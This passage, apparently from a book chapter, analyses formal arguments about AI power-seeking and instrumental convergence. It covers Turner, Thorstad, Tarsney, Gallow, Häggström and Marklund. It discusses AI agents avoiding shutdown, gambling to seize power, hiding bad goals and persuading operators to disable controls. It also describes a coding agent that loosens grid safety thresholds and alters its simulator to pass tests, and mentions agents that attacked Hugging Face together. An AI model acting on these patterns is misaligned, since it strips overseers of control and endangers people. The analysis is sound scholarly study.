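Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Training can leave a system with a goal that nobody chose and that its developers may not know. But if survival, money and influence help with nearly every goal, people could still predict some of what the system will do.

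Bostrom argued for the thesis informally. Later writers have tried to prove versions of it, which forced them to say exactly what "a wide range of final goals" means.

### What "most goals" means

There are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can count the ones that favour power. The proofs instead assume that no outcome has an advantage over any other before we learn what the agent wants. Suppose a robot could end up in the kitchen, the hall or the garage, and values them at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign the numbers to the rooms, and each counts equally. The kitchen has the highest value in two of the six.

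A claim that one option is better than another holds for "most goals" if, for any starting set of numbers, at least as many assignments of those numbers support the claim as support its opposite. This describes our ignorance of the agent's goals and is not a finding about the goals real systems have.

### Rewards, discounting and power

The best-known proof comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their world consists of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function *R* gives every state a number, and the agent collects that number whenever it visits the state. The total value of a run that starts in state $s_0$ is

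$$R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots$$

where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 that is two steps away is worth 2 now. If γ is 0.99, it is worth about 7.8. An optimal policy is one that gives the highest expected value from every state.

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over reward functions:

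$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of acting optimally from state *s* when the reward function is *R*. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If a robot in a corridor must choose one of two rooms and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three rooms, its power is 3/4.

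This definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy, which can overstate its power. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy leads you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the policies it would actually find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends comparisons of power to agents whose policies are slightly worse than optimal.

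### Why the larger set of options wins the count

Suppose one action leads to a small part of the world and another leads to a separate, larger part. Suppose also that the larger part contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that after we relabel some states, the agent can do everything there that it could do in the smaller part. Turner and colleagues prove that going to the larger part is then optimal for most reward functions, in the sense of "most" just given.

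The proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes the smaller part better. Swapping the rewards of the smaller part's states with those of their copies in the larger part produces an assignment that makes the larger part better. Two different assignments never become the same one after the swap, so at least as many assignments favor the larger part as favor the smaller.

Few environments have the exact symmetry this requires. A second theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that maximize their average reward over the very long run. These agents tend to end up wherever there are more states, or cycles of states, in which they could remain. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, in which case most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

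We can count goals by hand in a small case. Suppose a robot must either settle permanently in the kitchen, the hall or the garage, or shut down, and its rewards for these four end states are 10, 7, 3 and 0 in some order. Each of the 24 possible orders is a different goal, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so it is best for one goal in four. Any four different numbers would give the same fraction. If there were 99 rooms, shutdown would be best for one goal in 100.

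The count doesn't measure how much better the best option is. A robot that values the hall at 10 and shutdown at 9.99 counts fully as one that avoids shutdown, though it would make almost no effort to avoid it.

The option that gives an agent more power is not always the one that most goals favour. Suppose a direct road leads to two cities, and a longer road leads to the same two and a third. The longer road keeps more options open, but a traveller who is equally likely to prefer any of the three cities has reason to take it only one time in three. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same odds, in which an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal half as often as one that leads to a power of 2/3.

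The theorems also don't show that agents that seek power will come into conflict with people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this an extrapolation and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. Thorstad adds that an agent whose goal is to save whales would also seek power in their sense, because it would want to be well placed to save them.

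### Counting sheep

In one objection, Thorstad makes a small change to the model. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave.

Suppose the robot can still settle in one of three rooms, and Dreamland has nine states. Nine of the 12 places where the robot could stay are in Dreamland, so Dreamland contains the best one for three out of four goals. The same reasoning that implied the robot would avoid shutdown now implies that it will enter Dreamland and never return.

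Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two possible answers, and that both weaken their case. They can accept the prediction, but then developers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same and wouldn't be attracted by their number. But then the number of states can't explain why agents would avoid shutdown either.

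The second answer is more plausible, but someone then has to judge which differences between outcomes an agent is likely to care about, and the theorem can't supply that judgement. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows how much the result depends on this judgement, using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player can first go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that it will die unless it goes down. If it cares about which action it takes first, going down is best for only one goal in five, so most goals lead to death. If it cares about what it can see on the screen much later, most goals favour going down, because far more of the possibilities require survival.

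The Dreamland case is a weaker objection to Bostrom's informal thesis. A machine that wants paperclips has no use for Dreamland, however many options it offers, but it does have a use for steel. Bostrom starts from particular goals and considers what would help achieve them. His argument supports convergence among goals that concern the outside world, but it doesn't establish how many of an AI system's possible goals are of that kind.

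### Permuted values and trained values

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide up the outcomes, the theorem would still describe only what happens when we shuffle an agent's values. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He thinks how many shuffled versions favor seeking power matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

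Thorstad gives himself as an example. When an old lady wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. That is three in four, the same proportion that made the robot avoid shutdown. But nobody would infer that Thorstad was lucky not to become a criminal, or that he would be more likely to become one if we thought of more crimes. His upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either.

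Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. The count is therefore not the probability that real systems will seek power.

Thorstad goes further and argues that a superintelligent system with imperfect training would still reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. His evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can understand a limit and still exceed it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

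Those agents' values don't look randomly assigned either. Most of them pursued something closely related to what training had probably rewarded, a pass from the scorer. The video-game character that ran past the coin had likewise learned to reach a place where it had always been rewarded. If unintended goals follow patterns like these, we should learn more about the goals of future systems by studying the patterns than by counting permutations.

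### Agents that training can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli respond to a different worry, that real agents are never optimal. They show that the counting argument can replace optimality with a much weaker assumption, that the agent's decision procedure is "retargetable". This means that changing the procedure's settings, such as a utility function or the reward function that developers use in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

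Let *A* be a smaller set of outcomes and *B* a larger one. Suppose that for every setting that makes the procedure choose *A* over *B*, there are *n* swaps that each make it choose *B* instead, and that no two of these swaps ever produce the same setting. Then at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*. In the three-room robot example, the value of shutdown can trade places with the value of any one of the rooms, so *n* is 3 and at most one setting in four favours shutdown, which matches the earlier figure.

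The result covers many kinds of agent, including satisficers, which pick at random among all the options that are good enough. Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by eating a cherry, eating an apple or dying, and values these at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser dies in the two orders out of six that put death first. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 always survives in the two orders that put death last. In the other four, death is one of two acceptable options, so the satisficer dies half the time. Across all six orders, each agent dies one time in three.

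An agent that ignored its values and picked one of the three endings at random would also die one time in three. Turner and Tadepalli count this agent as retargetable too, along with one that always chooses the worst option by its own values. The result therefore comes from the number of outcomes and has little to do with rationality. The agent does need to be competent enough to reach the outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

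Whether changing the reward can redirect an agent depends partly on how it is trained. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the reward could not send it elsewhere. A method that explores further can be redirected. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword in another room, swapping the two rewards will send it to the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and that with most reward functions they will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

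The first half of this is plausible, since people want AI systems they can direct to many tasks. But the second half still counts every setting equally, while developers choose settings deliberately and test the results. Thorstad's objection about permutations therefore applies to training rewards just as it did to utilities. Dreamland applies as well, because adding harmless outcomes makes the harmless set the larger one. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build such agents, and that they give no cause for concern if an AI system's aims match human interests.

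Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar built on the same model in their 2023 paper "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents". An argument about trained agents can improve on the original count by holding fixed whatever training has settled. Suppose training has settled how much a robot values three familiar rooms, but not how much it values shutdown or three rooms in a new building. If every ranking of those last four values is equally likely, shutdown ranks first among them in one case out of four, regardless of how much the robot values the familiar rooms.

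But training seldom leaves every way of assigning values to outcomes equally likely. If developers often switch the robot off during training and reward it for cooperating, the value it places on shutdown can no longer be swapped freely with the values it places on other outcomes. The same is true of the values it places on new rooms if they depend on how much those rooms resemble familiar ones. So the count could apply to a trained system only in situations unlike its training in every relevant respect, and someone would have to show that a real choice about shutdown is such a situation.

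### Gallow's weaker biases

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks how much follows if we assume very little about what an agent desires. According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow finds that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think seeking power is one of them. Thorstad reports that the biases Gallow finds include a tendency for superintelligent agents to keep their options open.

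Gallow gives two reasons why this need not lead to catastrophe, even though it sounds close to Bostrom's thesis. First, disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with, for example by trading or negotiating. Second, an agent can be biased towards preserving its options without being biased towards making them as secure as possible.

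Gallow concludes that we can't show agents will seek power in any worrying sense without assuming more about what they are like and what motivates them. Tarsney observes that this is mainly a negative result. It removes a reason to expect catastrophe but doesn't give us reason to think that AI systems won't seek power.

### Power as a larger choice of lotteries

Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis contains some truth and tries to state it more generally than earlier theorems did. Those theorems typically assume that an agent adds up rewards from separate moments, which excludes goals such as playing a whole song well. Tarsney's agent can value final outcomes in any way, and it reaches them through a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance.

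His "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of utilities. The only agents he excludes are those that don't care what happens. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose the agent must choose between two situations, and some relation, such as "gives more power than", ranks the first above the second. The relation is:

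- weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the first as the second;
- strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the first;
- absolutely convergent if it is certain to choose the first.

Each must hold for every probability distribution that meets the conditions.

Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities for outcomes. In any situation, each plan the agent could follow produces a lottery over final outcomes, and more power means a larger set of available lotteries. He considers four ways of making "larger" precise:

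| The first situation gives more power if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery the second offers, and others besides (inclusion) | Strict |
| it extends the second's lotteries in every direction (interiority) | Absolute |
| inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | Weak only |
| interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

To see the difference between the first two, suppose one situation lets an agent bring about *A* or *B*, and another lets it bring about *A*, *B* or *C*. If *C* is its favourite, it chooses the second situation. Otherwise the two situations are equally good, and it picks at random. Leaving aside ties between outcomes, it chooses the second with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

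Now suppose one situation lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.6, with the rest split evenly between the other two, while another lets it reach 0.8. An agent that assigns the outcomes utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.7 in the first situation and 0.85 in the second. The second is better whichever outcome the agent favours, so the agent is certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can improve an agent's prospects in roughly this way.

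Relabelling weakens the result because it treats different outcomes as interchangeable. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of $o_1$, a 1/3 chance of $o_2$ and a 1/6 chance of $o_3$. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively, the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels $o_1$ and $o_2$ in the lottery for going up, it matches the first of these, so going down counts as offering everything that going up does and more. Yet an agent that prefers $o_1$ to $o_2$ goes up and one that prefers $o_2$ goes down, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either.

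Inclusion also avoids the problem with Dreamland, because it compares which outcomes are available rather than how many. Dreamland may offer a thousand ways of counting sheep, but it offers no way of reaching the kitchen, so it doesn't count as giving more power than a building with three rooms. With relabelling, a big enough Dreamland does count as giving more power than the building.

Tarsney uses inclusion to argue that agents have reason to survive. A surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival offers at least the same lottery and usually others. He admits that this idealises a little. A machine whose goal is to be off by noon can't achieve it by staying on until evening, so survival closes off an outcome for that machine.

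His definition can also test Gallow's point about guarding the bridge. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its options, and losing them has the same result as choosing to do nothing. Suppose also that it can raise the chance to 99 per cent without giving anything up. It could then still reproduce every lottery it had before, by sometimes doing nothing, and it would gain new ones. Under these conditions, securing its options increases its power in the sense of inclusion, and a random agent is more likely than not to do it. But if securing them meant getting rid of people, the agent would lose every outcome that involves those people. Neither set of lotteries would then include the other, so inclusion could not rank them.

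Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, it is obviously worth having. Tarsney grants that his own first two results are elementary but argues that they are still informative, partly because an agent that values power may take risks to get it. He adds that one person's having power in his sense need not leave anyone else with less. For example, if everyone sharing a pizza would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each of them would have complete power over the order.

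### A veto or extra tickets

Most real choices involve giving up one possibility to gain another, so the set of lotteries available in one situation rarely contains all of those available in another. A measure that ranked every pair of situations by power would help, but according to Tarsney's fifth proposition, no such ranking can be even weakly convergent.

A committee might draw lots to pick one of ten projects, with one ticket for each, and offer one member either a veto, which removes one project from the draw, or two extra tickets for a project of her choice. With the veto, each of the nine remaining projects has a 1/9 chance. With the tickets, her chosen project has a 3/12 chance and each of the others has a 1/12 chance.

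Suppose she is easy to please and gives nine projects a utility of 1 and the remaining one 0. The veto guarantees her a utility of 1, while the extra tickets give her an expected utility of 11/12. If she is instead hard to please and gives one project a utility of 1 and the other nine 0, the veto gives her an expected utility of 1/9 and the tickets give her 1/4.

Whether a random agent would probably choose the veto therefore depends on whether random agents are mostly easy or mostly hard to please. The assumption that no outcome has an advantage doesn't settle this by itself, because it is consistent with both possibilities. Any ranking that covers every pair of situations has to place the veto above, below or level with the tickets, and each of these placements will be wrong about some agents.

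This limits what we can predict from the convergence thesis. We can predict that an agent will probably take free information or free computing power, but we generally need to know something about its goals to predict whether it would rather be able to block a few bad outcomes or promote a few good ones.

### What survives without expected utility

Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts the argument that optimised agents must satisfy it. Turner and Tadepalli relax it to include satisficers and several other imperfect agents. But their main result for these agents still assumes that choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options, so it doesn't cover every alternative to expected utility theory.

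When outcomes are certain, this makes little difference, because Buchak's cautious agent values a certain outcome at its utility, just as an expected-utility maximiser does. The count for the robot with three rooms and a shutdown state therefore stays the same. The swapping argument would probably work for her gambles too, since her formula depends only on utilities and probabilities, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Existing proofs are even further from covering agents with gaps in their preferences. The general theorem about retargeting isn't stated in terms of utilities, but applying it to such an agent would require showing that swapping the agent's preferences redirects its choices in the required way.

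Inclusion is less robust. An expected-utility maximiser never loses by having an extra option, because it can ignore it. But the version of Buchak's agent that reconsiders at every step paid a dealer $100 to leave so that he wouldn't offer it a swap later. It would also have preferred him to leave for free, even though staying in the game offered it every lottery it already had and more. So an agent that expects its later choices to conflict with its present preferences may prefer to have fewer options. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it doesn't have this problem.

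The interiority result depends least on the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney's proof takes the best lottery in the less powerful situation and shows that the more powerful one offers an improved version, with some probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. An agent doesn't need to maximise expected utility to prefer the improved version. Buchak's agent would prefer it, and so would an agent with gaps in its preferences, provided that it prefers at least one outcome to another and likes a better chance of the one it prefers. If such agents compare whole plans, they should choose the more powerful situation. But interiority requires power to increase in every direction at once, which is even rarer in real choices than simple inclusion.

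## Would an agent that values power seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe?

An agent can prefer more power to less and still leave other people in charge. Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophic risk often overlook this, and he separates three claims that they tend to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

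The case for catastrophe needs the strongest of these claims, but most of the arguments support the weaker ones.

Thorstad uses his own desire for money as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer pays him every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

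Money helps with many of a person's goals, but robbing a bank to get it would damage some of them, and a person has to act on all of them together. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no other goals to weigh against the gain, so examples of this kind make extreme power-seeking look almost automatic. The theorems about power don't show that an agent would seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe either. An agent that wants to avoid shutdown would need to disempower everyone only if it saw no less extreme way to stay on.

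This is a good objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have scruples. People's scruples come from upbringing and social instincts, and an AI system might have neither.

### How much risk is power worth?

Tarsney describes an agent that can either stay in its present position or take a gamble, a choice that helps to show how far the agent would go to gain power. The gamble leads to a bad outcome with probability *p* and otherwise to a stronger position. For an AI system, the bad outcome might be that people catch it and switch it off.

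Let *S* be the value the agent places on the stronger position, *N* the value of its present position and *B* the value of the bad outcome. An expected-utility maximiser will gamble only if (1 − *p*)*S* + *pB* is greater than *N*, which means that

$$p<\frac{S-N}{S-B}.$$

Suppose a system values a stronger position at 0.95, its present position at 0.90 and a bad outcome at 0. It will gamble its present position for the stronger one only if the risk of the bad outcome is below 0.05/0.95, or about 5 per cent. For a second system that values its present position at only 0.30 but is otherwise the same, the limit is 0.65/0.95, or about 68 per cent. Both systems would like more power, but only the second would take a gamble that it would probably lose.

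By the same formula, a concern for others that fully restrains one system can make almost no difference to another. Suppose taking power would harm people, and each system cares about this enough to reduce the value of the stronger position from 0.95 to 0.85. The contented system now prefers its present position and would refuse even if success were certain. The discontented one would still accept a risk of failure of up to 0.55/0.85, or about 65 per cent.

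The limits also depend on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. Buchak's cautious agent instead squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. With the original values, it would accept a risk of about 3 per cent where an expected-utility maximiser would accept 5, and 44 per cent where the maximiser would accept 68. Such an agent might still try to seize power, but it would need better odds.

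Tarsney shows that if a more powerful position extends an agent's options in every direction, any expected-utility maximiser that cares about anything will accept some risk to reach it. But the acceptable risk could be only one in a million. To judge whether the agent would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe, we have to know roughly how satisfied it is with its present position, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it minds the harm.

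### Absolute power and a world of rivals

Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be worth more to an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goals. Absolute power would be at least as good for the committee member as the veto or the extra tickets, however easy or hard she was to please.

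Nobody will ever have absolute power in this strict sense. But a small change in the probabilities an agent can achieve changes its expected utility only slightly, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would be almost as attractive as absolute power. Tarsney concludes that most expected-utility maximisers would be tempted by such power, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or the downsides of seeking it were very large.

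His conclusion is quite different for a world with many powerful agents. Today, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power brings serious risks and rules out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. If advanced AI systems face similar conditions, knowing that power is useful may do little to help us predict what they will do.

So a system's situation matters as well as its goals. Rivals can make an attempt to seize power less likely to succeed, but only if they oppose it. Many systems that helped one another, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, might behave more like a single agent than like rivals.

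Tarsney thinks it plausible that power, in his sense, becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, though it need not be one in general. If people wanted to keep control of their future and a machine wanted something incompatible with that, the machine could have near-absolute power only if people lost theirs.

### Would intelligence bring better goals?

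Even if most possible agents would seize power when they could, developers might build one of the exceptions. Tarsney therefore identifies a further premise, that before releasing a system, developers can't be very confident they have trained this tendency out of it. He bases this premise on two claims. One is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals. The other is that it is hard to give a system the right goals, or at least to know that you have.

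If the orthogonality thesis is false, sufficiently intelligent systems might acquire scruples like Thorstad's on their own. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, something like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but argue that the two can't then be combined to show that AI poses an existential risk.

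They also doubt that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would solve the problem. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a mistake, and a superintelligent machine might too. If the argument is instead only about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would escape control. Go programs already find excellent means to their end without threatening anyone.

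In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. On this view, a machine that makes paperclips could be better than people at science, strategy and even ethical reasoning, and use all these abilities to make more paperclips.

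Such a machine could also reflect on its goal. If somebody asked it whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it could compare the two only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it would usually keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and any paperclips it finds, but promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine then accepts the new goal because it expects more paperclips to exist as a result.

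A machine can be generally intelligent without being disposed to change its final goal, which answers the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence". A machine can also know that people regard an action as wrong, or even that it is wrong, and still not care. Häggström leaves some questions about objective moral truth unsettled, but such truths would protect people only if the machine acted on them.

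Häggström's reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors is less helpful for predicting what real systems will do. Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't come to see that another goal was worthier, and Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been simply to maximise paperclips. That is consistent, but it makes the goal's stability part of the machine's definition. A trained system might not have a final goal in this sense. Häggström says it is debatable whether even humans do, and he thinks this lack of clarity makes human goals easier to change.

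The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one that makes hostile AI seem likely. A car without brakes is also possible, but that doesn't show how common such cars are. Even if intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, developers might still be able to give AI systems good goals.

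### How bad would the errors have to be?

The usual way to fill this gap is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity. It follows that many intelligent agents would seek that much power.

Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't need to take over the world. Misalignment would lead to disempowerment only if the error were more extreme. The system might, for instance, regard human disempowerment as much less bad than it is, or want something else so strongly that getting a feasible amount of it would outweigh disempowering everyone.

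He considers several reasons to expect errors this large. Designers may reward the wrong thing. For example, a program rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the far worse case, which Thorstad put to GPT-4o, of a system giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. Goals can also misgeneralise, as when a program that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful cut down whole forests elsewhere. A capable system with bad goals might also hide them.

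Thorstad accepts that some errors will escape detection, but he does not accept that they will be catastrophic. Many of the examples of such errors come from very simple systems, and he expects a broadly trained system to make fewer and smaller mistakes. One simple game-playing program had collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, GPT-4o explained why it would defeat the purpose of the game.

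He is right that none of these examples comes close to showing a system that would disempower humanity to achieve its goals. But GPT-4o's explanation, like its answer about tumours, is evidence only of what it understands. The green tea example is also unusually favourable, because it describes a system whose values are almost right in every situation. A system's values could be almost right in ordinary situations but badly wrong in strange ones that only a very capable system could bring about.

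### When only the outcome counts

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the strongest formal version of this worry. In the paper, an objective is "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes and "deontological" if it scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are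 too many possible failures to list in advance.

In their model, a designer's preferences about outcomes are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent an approximate reward function. The agent then learns how the world works and finds the policy with the highest expected reward. They define catastrophe by comparing two systems that are ignorant of the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over, which is useless but fairly harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

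Their main theorem says that a highly capable agent can stay above this threshold only if its reward function contains enough information about what the designer wants:

$$\text{information in bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{e}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-e}\right]$$

Here *v* is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1, and *e* is a little above the average result of optimising a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. Each outcome has an average probability, across the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and *a* is the highest of these averages. If *a* is small, the designer has to supply a long list of good outcomes, because the agent probably can't reach any particular one.

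The size of this requirement depends on *v*, *e* and *a*. If *v* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the reward function then needs at least 2.3 million bits of information, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many digital photographs. But for the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might include millions or billions of outcomes. Specifying that much information would be infeasible, but these figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

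The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, because people who don't want a hospital to lose power probably don't want a school to lose it either. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that *a* could be just as small for a group as for a single outcome. But this depends on how the outcomes are grouped. If one group included every future in which people kept control of their lives, a capable agent might nearly always be able to reach some outcome in it. Then *a* would be close to 1, and the designer would no longer need a long list.

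Marklund and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their agent receives its objective once, before it learns about the world, whereas developers could keep correcting a real system's objective. Today's deployed systems also don't explicitly maximise a reward function during use, though some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did. And the theorem shows how a capable optimiser could produce results that people would hate, but not that it would have to disempower them first.

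The result still weakens Thorstad's reply. An objective can match people's wishes in every case they thought to check, yet lead to disaster when a very capable system searches for the highest score. The danger depends on how hard the system searches as well as on how large the error is. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can do some good if the system optimises it only gently.

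*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that training never makes a model satisfy its objective perfectly, because data, computing power and model size are limited. This adds another gap between what developers want and what they get, but it also counts against assuming that a trained system will find the best possible policy for its objective. Maier and colleagues expect strong optimisation to end in loss of control only if instrumental convergence holds, so their argument doesn't independently support instrumental convergence.

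### Actions ruled out in advance

An agent might refuse certain actions, such as deceiving its operators or disabling their controls, no matter what it stood to gain. The gamble's formula assumes that only the value an agent places on the results could stop it from seizing power. The formula would not apply to an agent with such limits, because no probability of success would be high enough for it to take those actions.

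Tarsney considers agents with an aversion to seeking power. If an aversion could be arbitrarily strong, we couldn't be certain that an agent would take any particular action, however useful. But he suggests that power-seeking might still be more likely than not, because if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, and power is also useful. This reasoning depends on our not knowing the agent's preferences, whereas developers who train a system to refuse certain actions are trying to make aversion much more likely than attraction.

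Whether a very capable system would keep to such a refusal depends on what it refuses to do. If it won't disable its operators' controls, it might persuade one of them to do so instead. Developers could forbid that too, and then any other step that might have the same result. But almost everything a capable system does has some tiny chance of contributing to a forbidden result. The system would be useless if it refused every such chance, but if it accepted chances below some limit, it would again be trading risks against benefits, at least up to that limit.

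Häggström's point about changing goals raises another difficulty. Suppose a system refuses to seize power itself but doesn't mind what its future versions do. It could remove the refusal without breaking its rule, and doing so might serve its other goals. A system that also refuses to make changes that would lead a later version to seize power has a reason to leave the rule in place. But a system that wants as few seizures of power as possible might seize power to prevent several other seizures. These three systems could behave identically until one of them had the chance to rewrite itself or stop a rival.

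Greater capability therefore doesn't have to weaken a limit on a system's actions. A more capable system is better at finding ways around a rule, but it is also better at recognising that these workarounds go against the rule's purpose. Whether it uses them anyway depends on what it cares about. The July incident shows that current limits are unreliable.

Developers also have a reason to keep rewarding outcomes. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas a system that only imitates people can't be expected to find a cure they haven't found. But if a system succeeds by breaking a rule and nobody notices, rewarding the outcome also rewards breaking the rule.

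## Can the case for catastrophic risk be made without these premises?

An AI system that breaks a rule to earn a reward need not be an expected-utility maximiser. Some writers on AI risk conclude that the case for catastrophic risk never depended on maximisers, because a system can pursue goals and benefit from power even if its preferences violate several axioms of expected-utility theory. Others describe catastrophes in which the AI has no goals of its own. Each of these arguments replaces one premise with another, so its strength depends on how plausible the new premise is.

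### Planners with inconsistent goals

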